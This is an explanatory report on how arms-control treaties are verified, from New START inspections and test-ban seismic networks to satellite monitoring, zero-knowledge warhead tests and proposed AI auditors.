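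New START's real odds were different. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile only during the ten inspections at sites with deployed weapons, so the first column is the better guide to the warhead limit. They could also use satellite images to choose where to go, which should improve on random selection. But the calculation assumes that every violation is on the list of 200 silos and that inspectors recognise it when they see it. A missile hidden in an undeclared tunnel would never be in the sample.

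### From counting battleships to opening silos

Governments have often limited the weapons that were easiest to watch. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted large warships without inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The same powers could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

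The first long argument over inspections was about underground nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

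The two sides then argued for years over how many visits to allow. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, when the Americans wanted 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

The American negotiator Arthur Dean had tried to set the number of inspections by a formula. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) describes his request for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year, which would have meant 12 inspections, while American estimates led to a maximum of 20. Dean later suggested that eight to ten might be enough. He also argued that three inspections would in practice be only one, because a country would never want to use its last and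 would face a dispute each time it used another. The Soviet side claimed that Dean himself had offered three, which he denied.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. If five of 60 unexplained tremors had been secret tests, three random inspections would have found at least one 23 per cent of the time, and seven would have done so 47 per cent of the time. But neither number was a threshold at which a ban became safe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Negotiators avoided the question in the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

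Satellites made the next agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 because neither side could monitor a freeze well enough from outside. By 1972 satellites had improved, and the SALT I agreements limited missile launchers without any inspections. The two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, but they kept the right to block spying unrelated to the treaties. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that this made the line between verification and espionage a sensitive one. Satellites also could not see inside missiles. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more.

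The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in the same year, lacked almost every step that New START later included. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a legal laboratory and an illegal one may contain the same equipment. Members did not have to declare a baseline, and no inspectors could visit. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheaters and still expose commercial and defence secrets.

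Inspectors gained access to missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. START extended inspections to long-range missiles in 1991, with 28 short-notice visits a year. New START cut the number to 18, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that on some of the new visits inspectors collected information that would previously have required two visits.

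Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the systems used for the INF Treaty, START and New START, although undetected cheating would not appear in that record. Weaker systems have failed. Before 1991, international inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared nuclear sites while the country came close to building a bomb elsewhere. Governments later gave the inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites.

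### What inspectors may see by accident

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections because monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the watching state without making the watched state easier to defeat. When no level of monitoring does both, the states keep arming, even though a verified limit would be cheaper for both.

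Their model shows what the watching state needs. Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the rival still notices the attempt with probability τ. Success is worth G more than being punished, while a state that is caught loses the benefits of the deal, worth up to S. Success also ends the deal, because the new weapons become known. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the state will comply if

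[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

With k = 0.5, S = 4, G = 20 and λ = 0.1, the rival must notice at least 31 per cent of failed attempts. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed, the minimum rises to 84 per cent. If inspections able to detect more than half of failed attempts would also show the rival how to win a war with few losses, the two states can agree on monitoring only in the first case, at any detection rate between 31 and 50 per cent.

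Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and some of the sites inspectors wanted to see were palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

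States may resist inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. In the early 1930s Britain resisted them partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the test-ban talks, gave a similar explanation in his memoirs. If Moscow had let inspectors in, he wrote, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

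A government can also exaggerate this danger. During the INF talks, Soviet leaders decided that their own generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

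In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon, argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both at home and between states, rather than the need for secrecy. Coe and Vaynman reply to earlier versions of this view that domestic critics are hard to satisfy because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would reassure them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a politician who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always demand more inspections than the other side could safely allow.

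### What better sensors and AI can change

Better technology helps most when it lets a state watch from outside, as satellites did before SALT I. It can also help inspectors decide where to go. In the example with 200 silos, suppose an AI system uses satellite images to mark 100 silos as suspicious, including 8 of the 10 that break the rules. If inspectors spread their 18 visits randomly over those 100, their chance of finding at least one violation rises from 62 to 81 per cent, even though 92 of the marked silos break no rules. The gain would shrink if the cheating state learned which features led the system to mark a silo and disguised its illegal silos.

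Daley warns that better AI makes it easier both to detect cheating and to infer other secrets from the same evidence. Images that show how many missile trucks leave a base may also show their patrol routes, which an enemy could use to target them. A government therefore has to consider what future software might extract from old images as well as what today's analysts can see. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could examine everything and report only whether a state had complied, much like Forethought's trusted AI intermediaries. Both states would still have to trust the third party to report honestly and keep their secrets.

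Better sensors cannot make up for a poorly defined limit. If a treaty bans a laboratory's purpose rather than its equipment, even a perfect photograph of the equipment will not show whether the laboratory is legal. An AI analyst can estimate the chance that a violation has occurred, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Daley considers how these problems would affect a treaty on AI itself. In his example, the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and request access to suspicious sites. These steps are much the same as New START's. But the records might expose valuable technical secrets. Daley also points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint,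 and a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give its rival warning.

### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. He also complained that Western experts had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases that Western inspectors now wanted to visit. His objection combined a political demand with the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia stopped sharing data and notifications, and the United States did the same.

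The limits themselves largely survived. American reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above them, and intelligence rather than inspections revealed the possible small excess in 2024. But estimates from a distance become less certain over time. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that commanders facing a wider range of possibilities will probably ask for more weapons.

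New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, and that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons and addressing China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part in disarmament talks at that stage.

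Woolf (2026) points out in *Four options for arms control after New START* that Putin's offer did not include exchanging data or notifications. By Nitze's standard, it would have given partial protection. American satellites could probably have spotted a large number of new silos in time but would have had more trouble detecting extra warheads inside existing missiles. Woolf doubts that limits without monitoring would serve American interests. She recommends that leaders discuss broad principles while experts work on practical measures such as notices of missile launches.

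In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) proposes a treaty that would keep inspections and data exchanges but set higher limits or none, almost the reverse of Putin's offer. This would leave the United States free to respond to China. Each country would declare its whole nuclear arsenal, and inspectors could visit warhead storage sites for the first time. The treaty could keep either side from building more weapons in response to a threat that did not exist, though it would not stop an arms race. It would also require the kind of access that Russia had just withdrawn.

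The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases any time soon. It suggests cooperative technical means, which is monitoring from a distance with the watched state's help. Satellites could then count launchers and bombers, though counting the warheads inside each missile would remain much harder.

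## Reading the monitoring data with AI

Cooperative technical means would replace inspectors' visits with images and sensor readings. Someone then has to turn that material into a judgement about compliance. For a treaty that limits bombers, the work has five steps:

1. **Collect:** A satellite takes an image of an air base.
2. **Detect:** Software or a person finds the objects in the image that could be aircraft.
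3. **Classify:** Software or a person decides which of those aircraft are bombers that the treaty covers.
4. **Compare:** A program checks the number of bombers against the number the government declared at that base.
5. **Refer:** If the numbers differ, an analyst studies the images and other intelligence and looks for an innocent explanation.

AI can already do much of the detecting and classifying of objects in monitoring data. If the government has declared a number, ordinary software can compare it with the observed count. People still have to judge whether a discrepancy is a violation, because an extra bomber may only be visiting for repairs and a false accusation could end a treaty.

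### Nuclear tests and nuclear fuel

These steps are more automated in the network that detects nuclear explosions than in most monitoring systems. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear tests, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty left legal. It has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it in Vienna already runs the monitoring system. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, about nine-tenths of which are in place. Of the stations, 170 record seismic waves, and the rest detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

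Each seismic station picks up many signals a day, most of them noise or small local tremors. Software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and where and when it happened. The organisation's older program groups signals whose arrival times fit a single source. A newer one, NET-VISA, starts from a statistical model of how often events occur in each region, how waves travel through the Earth and how likely each station is to detect them. It then searches for the set of events that best explains the whole record, including the absence of signals, so a supposed explosion becomes less likely if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing.

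NET-VISA's developers reported in 2013 that it missed around 60 per cent fewer events than the older program. Since 2018 the organisation has used both programs to suggest events to its analysts, who remove false ones, correct locations and add any that the software missed. Other measurements help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. For example, an event tens of kilometres underground is too deep to be a test, and an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. The organisation shares its data and lists of events with member states, which are responsible under the treaty for judging whether an event was a nuclear test.

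The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its cameras keep recording at nuclear sites after the inspectors leave. Reviewers then look through the footage for movements that the operator did not declare, such as a container of spent fuel leaving a storage pond. Software can skip the frames in which nothing moves, and the agency has been testing machine learning that recognises the containers. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that the IAEA also compares repeated radar images to find undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities. Countries must declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, so reviewers can compare the footage and images with those declarations.

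### Weapons on show to satellites

Three months before New START expired, Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications. Each country would also display its weapons to the other's satellites. The agreement could be informal. The precedent is the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified but both sides observed until 1986, relying mainly on satellites and other intelligence.

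The scheme needs both optical and radar satellites. Optical satellites take detailed photographs, but only in daylight and clear weather. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They are also particularly good at finding metal objects. The table shows what each side would do.

| What the other side wants to know | What the watched state does | What satellites and software do |
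|---|---|---|
| Does a silo or submarine tube hold a missile? | Opens the door during a time window that the other side chooses | Photograph the inside |
| How many bombers are at a base? | Paints a code on each aircraft | Count and classify them by radar, then read the codes optically |
| How many mobile launchers are at a base? | Marks the launchers and brings them into view | Count the marks |
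| How many warheads could a missile carry? | Takes off the missile's nose cover as a satellite passes | Count the cones that hold warheads |
| Has anyone moved warheads out of storage? | Lays chains or compacted sand across the access roads | Compare radar images and flag any disturbance |

The bomber check follows the five steps most closely. Radar images the base in any weather, and an AI program finds the aircraft, sorts them by type and counts those the treaty limits. When the sky clears, the system directs a sharper optical satellite to read the codes. Each code would give the bomber's type and declared base, so the other side could check that the aircraft was where it should be. Morić and Korda illustrate the automated count with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. This single example shows that the method can work, but not how often it would mistake a transport plane for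 a bomber.

When satellites monitor missile silos, the timing of an image matters as much as the image itself. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and needs heavy vehicles that satellites can see. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a country could load a missile while none was overhead. The other side therefore needs images more often than every 12 hours, and simulations suggest that commercial satellites could provide them. Building a new silo is much harder to hide. Digging one for the American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, teams of private analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

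The radar check on storage sites compares the timing of the waves that return on two satellite passes. If the ground has not changed between passes, the echoes match closely. A truck that crosses a sandy road or shifts a chain makes the echoes differ, so an analyst can learn that something moved even though no satellite captured the movement. The company ICEYE used this method to find the tracks of military vehicles in fields near Yelnya, in Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. An AI program could compare every pair of images and alert an analyst to unusual changes.

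### What satellites would miss

Morić and Korda include a commercial photograph of a submarine with its missile tubes open. Five bumps are visible inside, but the image is not sharp enough to show whether they are loaded missile canisters or seals that keep water out. Government satellites can take sharper images. An American one that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of 10 centimetres or better, about three times as sharp as most high-resolution commercial images. Images that sharp would probably show whether a silo was loaded or empty, unless the owner had put an inflatable missile or a false cover inside. The watched state could make the difference easier to see by lighting its silos, painting its missiles in bright colours or putting radar reflectors in the empty silos.

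Satellites also cannot tell whether a cone on top of a missile contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. Without inspectors' radiation detectors, Morić and Korda would count every cone as a warhead, which gives an upper limit on the number of warheads. This works for a treaty that caps warheads, because a country gains little by appearing to have more than it does. It would not work for a treaty that required countries to destroy warheads, since they could hand over dummies.

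Small violations would often go unnoticed. A crew could load an extra warhead and call the work maintenance, and only an unusual number of maintenance visits would give it away. Satellites do not yet watch continuously, so they would often miss the transfer of a few weapons. By Nitze's standard, missing such small violations may be acceptable while both countries have more than a thousand deployed warheads. Large-scale cheating would need more vehicles, storage bunkers and guards, each of which would make discovery more likely. Mobile launchers would be hard to count, as they were under New START. After the other side announced an inspection, the host had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw Russia use that hour to move launchers out.

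Morić and Korda argue that states would find this easier to accept than visits by inspectors, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away reveals little about a weapon's design. But the problem Coe and Vaynman describe also arises when monitoring reveals a weapon's location. Putin had already complained about attacks on the bomber bases that inspectors wanted to visit, and a rule that keeps bombers in the open would not reassure him. The proposal works better for mobile launchers, which could cover their marks and hide when they left on patrol.

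### Why most alarms are false

Violations are rare, so most of the cases that even an accurate system flags will be innocent. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 cases a system examines are violations. If it flags 95 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the innocent cases, it will flag about 10 violations and 100 innocent cases.

| | Violations | Innocent cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
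| All cases | 10 | 9,990 | |
| Flagged by one sensor | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Flagged by two independent sensors | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |

The system raises about 109 alarms, and only about 9 per cent of them point to actual violations. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would therefore make roughly ten false accusations for every correct one. The share of correct alarms falls further as violations become rarer. With a single violation among the 10,000 cases, it would be about 1 per cent.

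As in the example with 200 silos, the alarms are still useful for deciding where to look. If inspectors visited 18 of the 10,000 cases at random, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding a violation. If they visited 18 of the flagged cases instead, the chance would be more than 80 per cent.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, requiring both to agree cuts the number of alarms from about 109 to 10, nine of which are real. However, the pair misses about 10 per cent of violations, compared with 5 per cent for one sensor. Operators could instead make a single sensor stricter. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the share of violations caught to 70 per cent, there would be about 17 alarms, of which seven would be real. Somebody has to decide how many more missed violations to accept in return for fewer false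 alarms, and two rival governments may not choose the same balance.

It is hard to find two sensors whose errors are independent. If half of the first sensor's false alarms come from something that also fools the second, such as road repairs outside a weapons store, about 59 alarms remain and only 15 per cent of them are real. Two optical satellites are likely to make the same mistake about an inflatable missile. Seismic and radioactivity sensors are a better pair because they measure very different things, but even then a missing second signal does not rule out a violation. The test-ban network clearly recorded the shock from North Korea's nuclear test in 2009 but found no radioactive gas from it.

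These calculations also depend on error rates, which somebody has to measure. Treaty partners could stage violations without telling the system's operators and count how many the system caught. They could also record how many alarms proved real when checked. If alarms suddenly became more frequent after a software update or the first snow of winter, a fault in the system would be a likelier explanation than an increase in cheating.

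### An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification proposals for the convention since rejecting a draft inspection system in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant", although it had spent years spreading disinformation about biological laboratories in Ukraine that worked with the United States.

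The White House did not publish a plan. A blogger who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years points out in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The blog also describes an American event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. The speakers avoided questions about how to test such a system or maintain confidence in it.

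Meanwhile, the convention's members were negotiating in a working group set up in 2022. By February 2026 they had agreed that their 2027 review conference should create a new group to study compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over what the new group should cover. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy or convert existing stocks. Many other countries wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the convention's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. Members also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

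The United States again questioned the words "legally-binding" in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). China wants a binding protocol. By the end of August the negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, including most of the list of verification topics. But nothing is final until every country accepts the whole text. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting in December 2025, despite praising Trump's idea. The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will produce a plan for more talks about verification, but no system for carrying verification out.

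Critics of Trump's proposal doubt that members would trust a shared system. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) asks whether secret information used to train it might leak, and whether governments would believe conclusions that nobody could explain. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that AI cannot create verification powers that members have not agreed to. Fluegel reports that some experts are enthusiastic about AI and others very sceptical, but that none expects it to close the gap alone. He nevertheless urges diplomats to use the speech to draw the United States into talks it has long avoided. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, welcomed the proposal and said it was pursuing its own pilot.

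### Why laboratories are harder to check than silos

A missile silo has one military purpose, and New START defined when a silo began to count under the treaty. The ban in the Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose instead, so it covers even germs and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. But photographs can't show purpose, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. A laboratory can also clean the fermenter quickly before anyone arrives.

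Each of the five steps works less well as a result. Satellite images of a laboratory's roof reveal little about the work inside, so software would have to rely on indirect signs. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests looking for a sharp change in purchases linked to dangerous germs, or a sudden drop in publications from a laboratory that used to publish often. Both have many innocent causes, such as a new vaccine project or the loss of a grant. If such signs raised the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 1 to 10 per cent, the system would produce about 1,000 alarms, fewer than 1 per cent of them real.

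Developers would also struggle to train and test the software. Thousands of images of silos and bombers are available for training, but only a few secret biological weapons programmes are known, most of them decades old. With so few examples, nobody could say with confidence what share of violations a system caught.

The comparison step needs a declaration, and members of the convention have never agreed on a binding one. They exchange annual reports instead, but in 2025 only 113 of the 189 members submitted one, and 74 of those restricted access to it. A system trained only on public reports would have data from just 39 countries. It would tend to flag open countries, which publish enough for it to find something odd, and overlook secretive ones. If most of its alarms were about open countries, that would suggest it was measuring openness rather than compliance.

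Finally, an analyst who receives an alarm about biological weapons has nowhere to send it for a routine check. Under New START, a suspicious image could lead to an inspection, which provided a second source of evidence. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can ask each other for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack, but that comes too late to prevent it.

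Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting more modestly, with a voluntary one-year pilot that would use only public data and the annual reports. AI would translate the reports, point out gaps and suggest questions. A country would receive the reasons for any concern and have time to reply in writing before consultations began. The pilot would count as a success if reports became more complete, more countries took part and more questions were answered. Those results would be useful, but a country could achieve all of them by reporting carefully while still hiding a weapons programme.

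AI could also help the companies that make DNA to order. Many check orders against lists of known dangerous organisms, but an engineered sequence may not match anything on the lists. A model that predicted what a new sequence does could flag the order before the company fills it. This is easier than judging a laboratory's purpose, because the software examines the sequence itself and the company can hold the order while a person reviews it. Such screening might stop a small group that has to buy its DNA, but it wouldn't stop a government with the equipment to make its own.

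## Getting two adversaries to trust the same machine

A monitoring system, an AI go-between or an auditor of secret files is useful to two rival governments only if both believe its reports. Each has reason to suspect that the other has tampered with it. Engineers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, when they began to design equipment for checking nuclear warheads. It has proved hard even for a machine that only has to produce a yes-or-no result.

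### What the host and the inspector each need

If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to tell real ones from dummies. Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, so a radiation detector could help. But the full readings would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how its designers arranged it, which nuclear-armed states keep secret. An information barrier is equipment that takes such a measurement and reveals only an agreed answer, for example a green light if the object passes and a red one if it fails.

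Both sides have to trust this equipment. The host, which owns the warhead, needs to be sure that the equipment will not release secrets, and the inspector needs to be sure that the light shows what is in the container. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

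It is fairly easy to protect the host's secrets or to assure the inspector that the result is genuine, if only one of these is required. If the host builds the equipment, it can be confident that its secrets are safe, but the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns on the green light for a dummy. If the inspector builds it, the host may suspect a hidden memory that records those secrets. Both will want to be the last to examine the equipment before the inspection, but only one can be.

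MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, proposed a procedure to get round this:

1. Both sides design the equipment together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host privately checks several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. At home, the inspector takes that copy apart and compares it with the design.
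5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
6. They use it to inspect the warhead.

The random choice lets the inspector learn about equipment that the host was the last to examine. Suppose the host brings ten copies and has tampered with five. The tampering works undetected only if the inspector uses one of those five and takes home a sound one, which happens 28 per cent of the time. Tampering with more or fewer copies would lower the host's chances. If the inspector takes home three copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 13 per cent.

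These odds assume that taking a copy apart always exposes tampering, and that nobody alters the chosen copy afterwards. The inspector therefore has to guard a machine inside the host's building. The joint test in step 5 is also difficult, because a realistic test object would contain kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium and would belong to the host.

### Why an old computer may be easier to trust

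By 2019, almost thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both sides. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Most prototypes used fairly complex hardware or software, and one ran on a version of Windows XP. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for an inspector to check one by one.

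Kütt and Glaser built their own prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. A chip this simple leaves little room for a hidden function. Its makers are also unlikely to have sabotaged it to defeat a weapons inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chip was an original and not a modern imitation.

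The prototype records gamma rays from a reference warhead and sorts them into twelve energy bands. It then does the same for the object under inspection and calculates

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

where T is the count in a band for the reference and M is the count for the object. If the reference gave 1,000 counts in one band and the object gave 1,100, that band would add 10 to the total. The two governments would agree beforehand how high the total could go before the object failed. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the machine could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

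Like other systems that compare an object with a reference, this one has to store the reference measurement, which is secret. The alternative is to check a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. That avoids storing a secret, but once the host knows the thresholds, it knows exactly which dummies would pass.

The two sides can also divide the work of building the machine. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the software for it. Each side then reads the result on its own equipment.

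### The zero-knowledge warhead test

The computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, use marbles to explain a zero-knowledge proof. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but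 Bob cannot work out what it was because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets. Alice could cheat by preparing one uneven pair, but Bob would have a nine in ten chance of checking that pair.

Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies the idea to warheads. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the steps:

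1. The inspector accepts one warhead as genuine, perhaps after choosing it from a missile on active duty. The host declares that the other objects are identical to it.
2. The host privately prepares a set of detectors for each object. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host exposes the detectors in advance so that the bubbles form a negative image of the warhead.
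3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds more bubbles to the detectors behind it.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If an object matches the negative, every detector shows the same total, as if nothing had been in the way of the beam.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles. A thick part of the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles and a thin part enough to make 800, so the host preloads 700 for the thick part and 200 for the thin part.

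| | Detector behind the thick part | Detector behind the thin part |
|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host | 700 | 200 |
| Total with a genuine warhead | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 200 + 800 = 1,000 |
| Total with a dummy that lets more neutrons through | 700 + 500 = 1,200 | 200 + 800 = 1,000 |

The inspector sees only that both totals are 1,000, a number the two sides had already agreed on. Even the random variation around that number is what the inspector would expect with no object there.

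The host could try to disguise the dummy by preloading the detectors meant for it with 500 bubbles instead of 700. But the inspector might put those detectors behind the real warhead, where the total would be only 800. With one real warhead and one dummy, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in a single round and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping it in five rounds in a row. Glaser (2015) therefore puts the inspector's confidence at about 95 per cent after five rounds.

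Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their system confirmed a pattern identical to the reference and could detect patterns that differed significantly from it. They also calculated that in a larger inspection of ten objects, where each measurement has a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, a host using its best strategy would escape detection in one round at most 19 per cent of the time.

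In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the scheme and found several weaknesses. The test shows that the objects match, but not that any of them is a warhead. If the reference were an empty container, other empty containers would pass. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to trust the reference, and has to keep track of it between inspections.

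A failed test also reveals secrets, because an uneven result exposes part of the host's negative image. If the beam never switched on, for instance, the inspector would see the entire negative image. Slight misalignments could leak information gradually over many inspections, even if each result looked flat. Marleau and colleagues still thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute was valuable in itself and would work with other kinds of equipment.

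### From warheads to AI auditors

An AI auditor faces the same two demands. The government that hands over its files wants certification that the auditor will not leak them, and the other government wants authentication that the findings are honest. But the auditor's evidence is far more varied than a neutron count, and the question it must answer may be much vaguer than whether two objects match.

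In Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it has to answer. The auditor reads all of one side's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both sides its answers, how good its access was, and whether it noticed any attempt to mislead it. Afterwards the operator deletes the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult, because the most useful versions would need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

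A written report gives the other government reasons, which it may need before it accuses anyone of breaking a treaty, but every sentence could disclose something. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes releasing much less information. The parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, what they may submit and what it may answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model reads the company's code and databases, but only a "YES" or "NO" can leave the machine.

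The scheme depends on three properties:

- **No memory.** The model retains nothing from one case to the next.
- **Controlled information.** Data can enter and leave only by the agreed routes, and the parties can verify this.
- **A capable and trustworthy model.** It can do the task, and does it as the parties expect.

Shumailov and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model built into its own hardware. The parties would X-ray the hardware to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and wipe its memory by cutting the power. This setup closely resembles an information barrier for warheads, which should also hold no secrets when switched off.

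A machine that answers only yes or no can reveal a great deal if one side may keep asking questions, as can the encrypted comparison of two states' limits. Twenty answers can single out one possibility, such as the location of a missile launcher, from more than a million. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions to allow and how many.

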